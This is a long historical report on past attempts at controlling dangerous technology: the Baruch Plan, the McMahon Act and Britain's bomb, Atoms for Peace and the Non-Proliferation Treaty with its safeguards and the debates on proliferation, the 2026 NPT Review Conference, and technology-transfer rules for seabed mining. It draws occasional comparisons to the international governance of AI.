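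Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. Until then it could keep making them, and it did so during the talks. Its two uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were "running full tilt" at the time, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, one of the two plants.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

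Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament before international control. The N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months. Two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and the prevention of misuse, and the veto would stay "in any circumstances".

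| | American plan | Soviet plan of June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns or manages them | National governments keep them |
| Inspection | Right of entry, beginning with raw materials | No inspectors; a committee studies control |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | Owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | No great power can veto it | National laws, and Security Council action subject to the veto |

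Gromyko told a closed meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position then softened. In October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables published in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later. By the end of December, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still wanted a ban on atomic weapons first and a veto over punishment.

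### Who would go first

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order of steps because each had to consider what position it would be in if the process broke down halfway.

Under the sequence the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States had released some information but still kept its bombs. The Soviet disclosures would have given American bombers a list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

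Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no reliable way to find out whether anyone else was building them. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, explains that the country was also sending its soldiers home and that American officials relied on the bomb to discourage a Soviet advance in Europe. The United States would have kept its scientists and probably much of its industry, so it could have built new bombs, but not in time to stop an advance that had already begun.

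This is the commitment problem from the previous section, and the remedy suggested there was to move in small steps. That was hard here, because a survey thorough enough to find a hidden Soviet plant would also have revealed targets to an attacker. Openness was risky for the Americans too, because it could have exposed how few bombs they had. At the end of 1946 they had about seven, although a war plan that January had called for 196.

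Removing the veto would have done less for enforcement than Baruch claimed. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that only war could punish a great power that broke the treaty, and other states could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The veto mattered to Soviet officials because the United States could count on a majority in most UN bodies. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would have been placing its atomic industry under a board where its main rival could usually outvote it.

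### The vote and the Soviet bomb

On 20 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan in principle by ten votes to none. Poland abstained and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). The commission voted on the full report on 30 December, after 28 weeks and 82 meetings by Time magazine's count. Ten states again voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In a cable home, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), complained that Gromyko wanted to throw away six months of work and return to where the talks had stood in June.

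Kihss (1946), reporting for the New York Herald Tribune, called the UN Atomic Energy Commission's vote a triumph for the American plan. The supporters included Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and every great power except the Soviet Union. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Debate went on into 1948 without result, and the UN later dissolved the commission. A much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957.

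The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Bush and Conant's forecasts had been off by a year or two, and Groves's by about fifteen years. The world had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

The theory of preventive war also applies to the years of the American monopoly. The United States had a large advantage that it was bound to lose. Air force generals argued for using force, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. Truman's government did not attack, which Zaidi and Dafoe attribute partly to a tired public, a tiny stock of bombs, poor information about targets and the likelihood that Soviet armies would overrun Europe in response. Many officials also expected the monopoly to last for years. This restraint fits the bargaining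 model, since a war would have been very damaging and power seemed to be shifting slowly, but the Americans had misjudged how fast it was shifting. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have prompted a war, so better monitoring may not always make rivals safer.

### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were. The consultants almost certainly were sincere; Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that they believed their plan could work. Baruch is harder to judge. Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), calls his version an "obvious propaganda ploy". Other historians put more weight on his vanity, his wish to protect private business and his fear of Soviet cheating. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control, but the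 committee was publishing the study to encourage a new round of arms talks and had reason to be generous.

These views can be reconciled. Baruch could make his offer sincerely and still choose terms that would do his country little harm if Moscow refused, because he expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades without a deal. But Truman lost interest as relations with Moscow worsened during 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year his administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

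Less evidence survives from the Soviet side, but it suggests that the Soviets would have refused any plan that stopped their bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The cables show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely, but this could also mean that they only wanted to deny the Americans a political advantage. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. Because Gromyko was an interested party recalling events from decades earlier, the date of the crash programme is better evidence.

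Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes could have produced it. They doubt that a clearer plan or a better negotiator than Baruch would have saved the talks. They think success would have needed a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 and been replaced by milder men, or one in which the United States and the Soviet Union were equally strong and could give up the same things at the same time. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That explanation is too broad, because ten governments, including Britain and France, which both later built bombs, voted for an authority with power over mines and factories on their own soil. The plan failed because the two states whose consent mattered most would have been in danger during the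 transition.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe drew from it for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one failure proves little about whether international control can work, so they focus more on how people made decisions. They find it striking that a proposal that would have sounded absurd in 1944 was official American policy by 1946. It got that far because people feared the bomb and had just lived through a war that ordinary diplomacy had failed to prevent. Much of the support was shallow, though. Officials backed control while it was popular or useful to their department, and dropped it when a spy scandal broke or Soviet policy hardened. Zaidi and Dafoe also make the more unusual suggestion of looking for allies among officials about to leave office. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his strongest appeal for control at a cabinet meeting just before he retired.

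Secrecy also harmed the American side. Groves won arguments by telling opponents that they lacked the facts, and military planners prepared for atomic war without knowing how many bombs the United States had. Scientists were essential to the plan but had little influence after Truman appointed Baruch.

The study lists several reasons why AI would be harder to control. Private companies build it, it already earns money worldwide, and its development is harder to observe than a nuclear test. A country with enough bombs to survive a first strike also gains little from more of them, but there is no known level at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI research as far more open than atomic research, which was fair in 2021 but is much less true of the leading companies now.

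The consultants' reasoning about ownership can be applied to AI. Advanced chips are the closest thing to uranium, since frontier models need them in large numbers and few firms can make them. If an international body owned all the largest data centres, any other data centre of that size would be a warning sign, as a national enrichment plant would have been. Some current proposals for an AI agency build on this idea. The comparison fails once a model is trained, because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied, and a thief can run the copy on far fewer chips than training required. There is also no accepted way to denature a model, removing its military uses while keeping its civilian ones. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog essay, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The events of 1946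 support the doubt about a monopoly, but they cannot show that partial measures would do better, since the Soviet and American governments did not seriously try any that year.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

While Baruch was proposing to share atomic energy with a world authority, Congress was about to end cooperation with Britain. The British had started the first concerted bomb programme, then moved their scientists into the American one as junior partners. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the war, but they told almost nobody. Truman disregarded the agreement when he learned of it, and the members of Congress who wrote the new law did not know it existed.

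Truman signed that law, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946. It is usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. Its main purpose was to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, but it also barred the exchange of atomic information with all foreign countries, including allies, until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Baruch's failure therefore left Britain shut out. A spy scandal that February had worsened the mood, especially after police arrested a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

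In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told colleagues that Britain needed its own atomic bomb, whatever it cost, so that no future foreign secretary would be treated as the American Secretary of State had just treated him. A small group of ministers secretly decided to build one in January 1947, and Britain tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe date the restart of the British bomb project to the bombing of Japan, a year before the McMahon Act, so the Act does not by itself explain the British bomb. Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974), traces the decision to build the bomb largely to a feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. The Act removed the alternative of relying on a joint programme and made the British repeat expensive work they had helped the Americans do. It delayed the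 British project but did not stop it, partly because British scientists returning from the American laboratories remembered what they had learned.

Britain could still bargain with its wartime claim to half the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up much of that uranium, along with its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

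Full cooperation returned only in 1958. The Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite the previous October, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb a month later. Congress then changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified. France, which did not, tested its first bomb in 1960. The rule gave the most help to the ally that needed it least, and every other ally could see that it would have to build a bomb first to gain access. Even so, Britain did not stay independent for long, and within five years it had agreed to buy American missiles to carry its warheads.

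## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty: nuclear help in return for restraint

By the end of 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had atomic bombs. Plans for international ownership had failed at the UN, and secrecy had not kept the technology in one country. The United States then began offering other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. That exchange grew into the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which almost every state has joined. The treaty has lasted longer and covered more states than any other bargain that trades access to a dangerous technology for limits on its use.

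### From the speech to the treaty

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material give part of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal required far less of the Soviet Union than Baruch's plan had, since no international body would own Soviet mines or inspect Soviet laboratories. It also had a military purpose, because Eisenhower expected the contributions to drain the smaller Soviet stockpile faster than the American one.

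Congress loosened the McMahon Act in 1954 so that American companies could export reactors, and the United States signed cooperation agreements with dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. It became an adviser and inspector rather than the fuel bank Eisenhower had proposed, because suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly. At first it inspected only the plants and material that governments chose to place under its safeguards.

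France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it took effect in 1970.

The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to give nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. Article II commits all other members not to make or acquire such weapons. Article III obliges those members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material and bans nuclear exports to them without safeguards. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to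 the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, but sets no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice.

### How safeguards work

Producing the explosive material is by far the hardest part of making a bomb, according to Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), a doctoral dissertation on nuclear trade. A state can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 percent in nature to 2 or 3 percent for reactor fuel and about 90 percent for weapons. Or it can run uranium through a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium chemically (reprocessing). Both enrichment and reprocessing have civilian uses, so inspectors concentrate on where the material goes.

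A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. Operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. For any period,

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 kilograms left. If it measures only 517, the missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, may reflect measurement error, or may have been diverted to a weapons laboratory. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which a state could make a first bomb, so this gap alone would not cause great alarm. Losses are harder to detect at large plants. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms a year with a measurement error of 1 percent could lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, within the margin of error.

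Inspectors therefore check the records, count and weigh items, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to discover a loss before the state could turn the material into a weapon. This gives them about one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

If the inspectors cannot settle a serious question, the agency's director reports it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The IAEA itself can punish a state only by ending its own assistance. In the Council, the five recognised nuclear powers kept the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

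Accounting for nuclear material works badly against a state that never declares a plant. Iraq, an NPT member, secretly enriched uranium in the 1980s with an old electromagnetic method. According to Fuhrmann's dissertation, the programme escaped notice largely because it used simple imported equipment that governments often did not control. After inspectors uncovered it in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites, but states can refuse to sign it. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. By then it had probably separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its threat to leave the treaty. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

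### India's reactor

India never joined the NPT, so its first nuclear test did not break the treaty. But it showed that the earlier, looser promises made under Atoms for Peace could do little to prevent such a test.

Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States sold it 21 tons of heavy water in February 1956, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so India needed neither an enrichment plant nor foreign fuel. The design was also ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. Between 1958 and 1964, India built a reprocessing plant with equipment from the United States and Europe, and Americans trained some of its staff. Few suppliers objected, because they assumed reprocessing was for civilian use.

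India had promised Canada and the United States to use the reactor and the heavy water peacefully, but neither contract gave inspectors the right to check. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it is now, because the United States had spent years studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, and Article V of the NPT promised the benefits of such explosions to members without nuclear weapons. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it did not accept the distinction between peaceful and military explosions, and it ended nuclear cooperation in 1976.

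The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its guidelines, published in 1978, required IAEA safeguards on exports and a promise not to use them for any nuclear explosion. They also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France took part although it had not joined the NPT. Otherwise, customers refused by other suppliers could have turned to France. In 1978 the United States made its exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear plants, including those built without foreign help. The NSG adopted the same rule in 1992.

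India's decision led to decades without nuclear trade, which slowed its nuclear power programme and harmed other high-technology industries, according to Weiss in *India and the NPT*. Even so, it tested weapons again in 1998, and in 2008 the NSG's 45 members exempted it from their rules at American urging, as *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* recounts. India kept its bombs and regained access to foreign reactors and fuel. Pakistan asked Washington for a similar exception and then contracted to buy reactors from China, and Iranian negotiators cited India's treatment when they resisted UN sanctions, according to Warburg.

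### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, looked for a pattern beyond India in more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) concluded that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. This held even for help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists.

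His dissertation of the previous year contains an early version of the analysis. For each country and year, Fuhrmann counted all the agreements that entitled the country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, he estimated that each additional agreement raised by 11 percent the hazard, roughly the chance that a country without a weapons programme would start one that year. A long-running rivalry with another state had a far larger effect, raising the hazard by 868 percent.

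Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began a weapons programme by the dissertation's dates. The dissertation puts Argentina's hazard of starting a programme 88 percent higher in 1978 than in 1968, adding 11 percent for each of the eight extra agreements. The effect compounds in this kind of model, so the increase should be about 130 percent. Without the other variables, though, each agreement raised the hazard by less than 2 percent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which variables the model includes.

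A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements, so the cause could also run the other way. Fuhrmann estimated the two effects together and still found that cooperation encouraged weapons programmes. Four scholars responded to his article in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had traced the danger in his own research to a much smaller category of help, which he called sensitive assistance. It covers help with designing bombs, supplies of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, and he counted only twelve countries that had received any since 1950. Kroenig's findings imply that suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely if they withhold a short list of items, while Fuhrmann's imply that cooperation would still encourage weapons programmes even if they did.

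Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, examined nuclear power programmes instead of agreements. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), he counted a country as having a programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. He pointed out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor.

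| Miller's comparison | With a power programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51 percent | 0.20 percent |
| Countries that sought the bomb and got it | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8 percent | 51.5 percent |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1 percent | 15.2 percent |
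| Years of seeking the bomb in which a country faced US sanctions | 29 percent | 8.9 percent |

The top row seems to give Fuhrmann only weak support, because it rests on about four new weapons programmes in one column and eleven in the other. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. After controlling for this, Miller estimated that a power programme raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 percent, an effect he could not distinguish from zero, while industrial capacity raised them about sevenfold. The estimated effect of a power programme was negative in seven of his nine main models. Argentina is the only country that had a power reactor running before it sought weapons, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted them.

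Miller argues that power reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. They attract foreign intelligence services and leave a country dependent on imported fuel and parts. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan over its weapons work, most officials at a Taiwanese meeting favoured accepting the American demands. They expected nuclear plants to supply half the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat and also gave up its programme.

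American intelligence analysts were less likely to miss weapons work in countries with nuclear power programmes, but they raised more false alarms, so their assessments were not much more accurate overall. Threatening to cut off nuclear supplies works only if suppliers carry out the threat. India and Pakistan both built bombs alongside power programmes, and the United States waived its sanctions against them when it had other priorities. American leverage has also shrunk. Of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, only four were US export sales.

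Another objection is that a country can gain from being close to a bomb without building one. Of 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing plants but did not acquire weapons, 15 had nuclear power programmes. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link* notes that Michael Shellenberger, a prominent supporter of nuclear power, presents the potential to build a bomb as a selling point because it might deter enemies. Miller replies that a country without a finished weapon cannot start a nuclear war.

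Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different kinds of help. Miller left out research reactors, one of which supplied India's plutonium. Training and research equipment add to a country's knowledge without making its economy depend on the supplier. A power station adds knowledge too, but its owner needs fuel for decades. On this reading, the safest help to give is the kind that leaves the recipient most dependent on the supplier.

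### Who gains from the treaty

India refused to sign the NPT because the treaty permanently divides states by when they first tested a nuclear weapon. China became a recognised nuclear power because it tested in 1964, while India, which tested ten years later, could join only by giving up its weapons. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an Indian minister and diplomat, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

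Many developing countries accepted the distinction but complain about Article IV. They gave up weapons in exchange for technology, and then a group of exporters, which most of them did not belong to, decided which technology they could buy. The exporters answer that the right in Article IV depends on keeping the promises in Articles I and II, and that an enrichment plant makes those promises easy to break. The United States has pressed some customers to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Miller advises against insisting on this, because customers can buy from Russia, which does not ask for it.

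The complaint about Article VI is harder to answer. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today, but all five recognised powers still have arsenals and are modernising them. H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum of historians, questions the familiar story that the nuclear powers promised disarmament and technology and then broke their word. Newer research suggests that Washington and Moscow colluded to stop other states from arming, without any noble aim. That would explain why Article VI has no timetable, though the states that relied on it would still be disappointed.

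Defenders of the treaty point out that nine states have nuclear weapons, rather than the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared. No state has acquired them while a member of the NPT, though only because North Korea left before its first test. The treaty is not the only cause of this restraint, since American alliances and threats also restrained Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the restraint benefits states without weapons too. Argentina and Brazil, for example, are each safer because inspectors can check that the other is not building a bomb. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, argues that governments have faced several of today's pressures to arm before and managed them without widespread proliferation.

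### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In April and May 2026, diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks in New York but failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that one important obstacle was a sentence in the eight-page draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats there, the United States insisted that the document criticize Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

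The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward for adoption, and called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". In an interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Chernenko, 2026, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*), the head of Russia's delegation pointed to the conduct of Israel and the United States. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the format and argues that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even if they cannot ignore them.

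Setting Iran aside would have been difficult because each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran replied that two nuclear-armed states had bombed plants that were open to inspectors. A government deciding whether to declare a plant now has to consider that the declaration may give an attacker a target, as Soviet officials feared in 1946. The treaty and the inspections it requires remain in force without a final document. But in November 2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

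### Where AI differs from uranium

The nuclear bargain depends on material that inspectors can count. Removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. States could declare AI chips as they declare reactor fuel, and inspectors could count them, though even a perfect count would not show what the chips were being used for. The large uncertainty about how many chips smugglers have taken into China also suggests that nobody could count them well today.

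Turning civilian material into a weapon also takes time. One older enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, needs 3,500 to 4,000 stages to reach weapons grade, and the six countries that mastered it took an average of 4.8 years from starting their programmes to enriching any uranium. Such delays give inspectors and diplomats time to act. A government with its own copy of a capable AI model may be able to retrain it for military work within days, and for some tasks it would only have to write a different request. AI also has no agreed threshold, comparable to 90 percent enrichment or a nuclear test, that marks where peaceful use ends.

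Some nuclear plants are harder to detect than comparisons with AI usually assume. Reactors are relatively easy to detect because they are large and hot, but a plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges gives almost no outward sign of its purpose. According to research that Miller cites, most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. The largest AI data centres are conspicuous, as reactors are, but a finished model can run in an ordinary server room, which is harder to find than a centrifuge plant.

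How far this bargain can apply to AI therefore depends on the level of access. Offering a model as a service resembles Russia's practice of supplying reactor fuel and taking it back after use, though the company can also see what customers ask of the model. Selling chips is closer to Canada's supply of a reactor to India, because the buyer keeps them if the relationship breaks down. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it has nothing left to withhold.

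## Seabed mining: compulsory technology transfer and its repeal

In the negotiations over the deep seabed, developing countries won a stronger promise of technology than the Non-Proliferation Treaty had given them, and gave up much less in return. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea required companies that mined the seabed under it to sell their technology to an international mining company. The United States and some of the other countries whose firms had the technology refused to sign. To persuade these countries to join, governments dropped the requirement in 1994.

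### Pardo's speech and the new economic order

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador, spoke to a committee of the General Assembly about the wealth of the ocean floor, above all manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo took his figures from a book by John Mero, who calculated that the Pacific nodules held enough nickel for 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of use, compared with 100 years' worth on land. A ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and its metal would sell for $40 to $100.

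A 1958 treaty gave each coastal state the seabed off its shores out to the greatest depth at which anyone could exploit it, so states' territory could expand as technology improved. Pardo predicted a scramble like the one for colonies in Africa. "The strong would get stronger, the rich richer", he said, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). He told poor coastal states that dividing up the ocean floor would not help them, because they could not stop an advanced country from mining their share. An American congressman had already objected that there was no rush, and that writing rules before the industry existed would discourage investors.

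In 1969 the Assembly voted by 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, that nobody should exploit the deep seabed until there was an international system for it. A year later, with no votes against, it declared the area the common heritage of mankind, which means that no state can own it and all states have a claim to share in its benefits. Earlier that year President Nixon had proposed that miners pay royalties to help developing countries. Governments thus agreed early that some of the money should be shared, but they spent the next twelve years arguing about who would run the mines.

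By May 1974, developing countries had a majority in the UN General Assembly, and the oil exporters had just shown that raw materials could give poor states power over rich ones. That month the Assembly called for a "new international economic order", with better prices for raw materials, more control over foreign companies and easier access to technology. The United Nations presents the Law of the Sea Convention as part of the same effort.

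The programme also called for a code of conduct on technology transfer, which governments negotiated from 1978 under UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Developing countries wanted a binding treaty, while industrial countries would accept only voluntary guidelines. They also disagreed about what a seller could demand. A company licensing a chemical process, for example, might forbid the buyer to export the product or require it to hand back any improvements. Developing countries wanted to ban many such terms, but industrial countries wanted to judge them by their effect on competition and to treat deals between a parent company and its subsidiaries more leniently. The last full session, in 1985, ended without a code. Nine years later, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property obliged its members to protect patents, which strengthened sellers' position.

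The industrial countries could reject the code without losing anything, since their companies were already selling technology on their own terms. Seabed miners were in a weaker position because they needed a title that other states would recognise. Few banks would lend the hundreds of millions of dollars a mine would cost if a rival could mine the same site.

### What a mining company had to do

Part XI of the Convention, which covers the deep seabed, set up an International Seabed Authority to grant that title. Under the 1982 rules, a company that wanted to mine nodules in the Pacific first needed a member state to sponsor it. It then had to survey an area big enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and give the Authority its data on both. The Authority chose one half and reserved it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company.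 Because the applicant did not know which half it would keep, it had good reason to divide the area fairly, and the Enterprise got a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

In return the company received an exclusive contract for the other half. The contract required it to transfer technology. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market on reasonable terms, the company had to sell it what the company itself was using, at a fair commercial price. The sale included manuals, training and technical advice. If the company rented its machines from someone else, it had to get the owner's written promise to sell to the Enterprise too, or stop using them. Developing countries that applied to mine a reserved site could also invoke the duty. The duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

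The company also had to wait for a production permit, because the Authority capped the output of seabed nickel to protect countries with mines on land. Member governments had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half through loan guarantees.

The Authority's supreme organ was an Assembly in which each country had one vote. A Council of 36 members took most of the executive decisions. In its original form, the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority* reserved four Council seats for states chosen from among the largest investors in seabed mining. Many important Council decisions needed a three-quarters majority. If every member voted, ten states could block a decision, so the four investors would have needed six allies to do so.

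### The American refusal

The United States had helped design this system. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, offered to help finance the Enterprise and to agree on terms for transferring technology, provided that private companies could mine alongside it. The Reagan administration reopened the question in 1981. The conference adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign.

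Reagan said that most of the Convention, which also covers shipping and fishing, was acceptable. He objected to Part XI partly on commercial grounds, because the output cap and the payments would discourage mining and a company would have to equip a competitor that had government financing and a free site. He also objected to the distribution of power. A review conference fifteen years after mining began could eventually change the system by a three-quarters majority and bind members that had voted against the change, so the United States could come under obligations the Senate had never approved. The Authority could share revenue with peoples that had not yet gained independence, which the administration took to include armed liberation movements. Reagan also wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other international organisations, and states were still negotiating a technology code at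 UNCTAD.

Some opponents added that the duty could give adversaries equipment useful for hunting submarines. The technologies did overlap, and in 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine with a ship supposedly built to mine nodules. But UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer*, which answers common objections to the Convention, cites Article 302, which lets states withhold information if releasing it would harm their essential security interests. The commercial objection was stronger, since the Convention had no similar exception for trade secrets.

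Developing countries had won a legal right to buy technology from mining companies, but the duty to sell it was a term of the Authority's contracts and did not bind companies that never signed one. A 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, already let American companies apply to their own government for a licence. The United States and several allies then agreed to respect each other's sites.

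### What changed in 1994

By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, and they would have had to pay for the Authority largely by themselves. They also had less to lose by making concessions. Metal prices had been low for years, nobody was mining the seabed commercially, and many governments that had supported state-run industry in the 1970s were now selling it off.

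After four years of informal talks, governments rewrote Part XI without formally amending it. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) lists the provisions that "shall not apply" and prevails over Part XI wherever the two conflict. Any state that has joined the Convention since then has also accepted the Agreement.

| | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market; governments promise to help if it cannot |
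| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states finance it | No duty to finance it; the Enterprise starts with joint ventures |
| Output | The Authority sets a cap | No cap and few subsidies; a fund helps developing countries whose mines suffer |
| Changing the system | Three quarters of members can eventually bind the rest | Changes need consensus in the Council |
| Most Council decisions | Two-thirds or three-quarters majority | Two-thirds majority, unless most members of any one chamber object |

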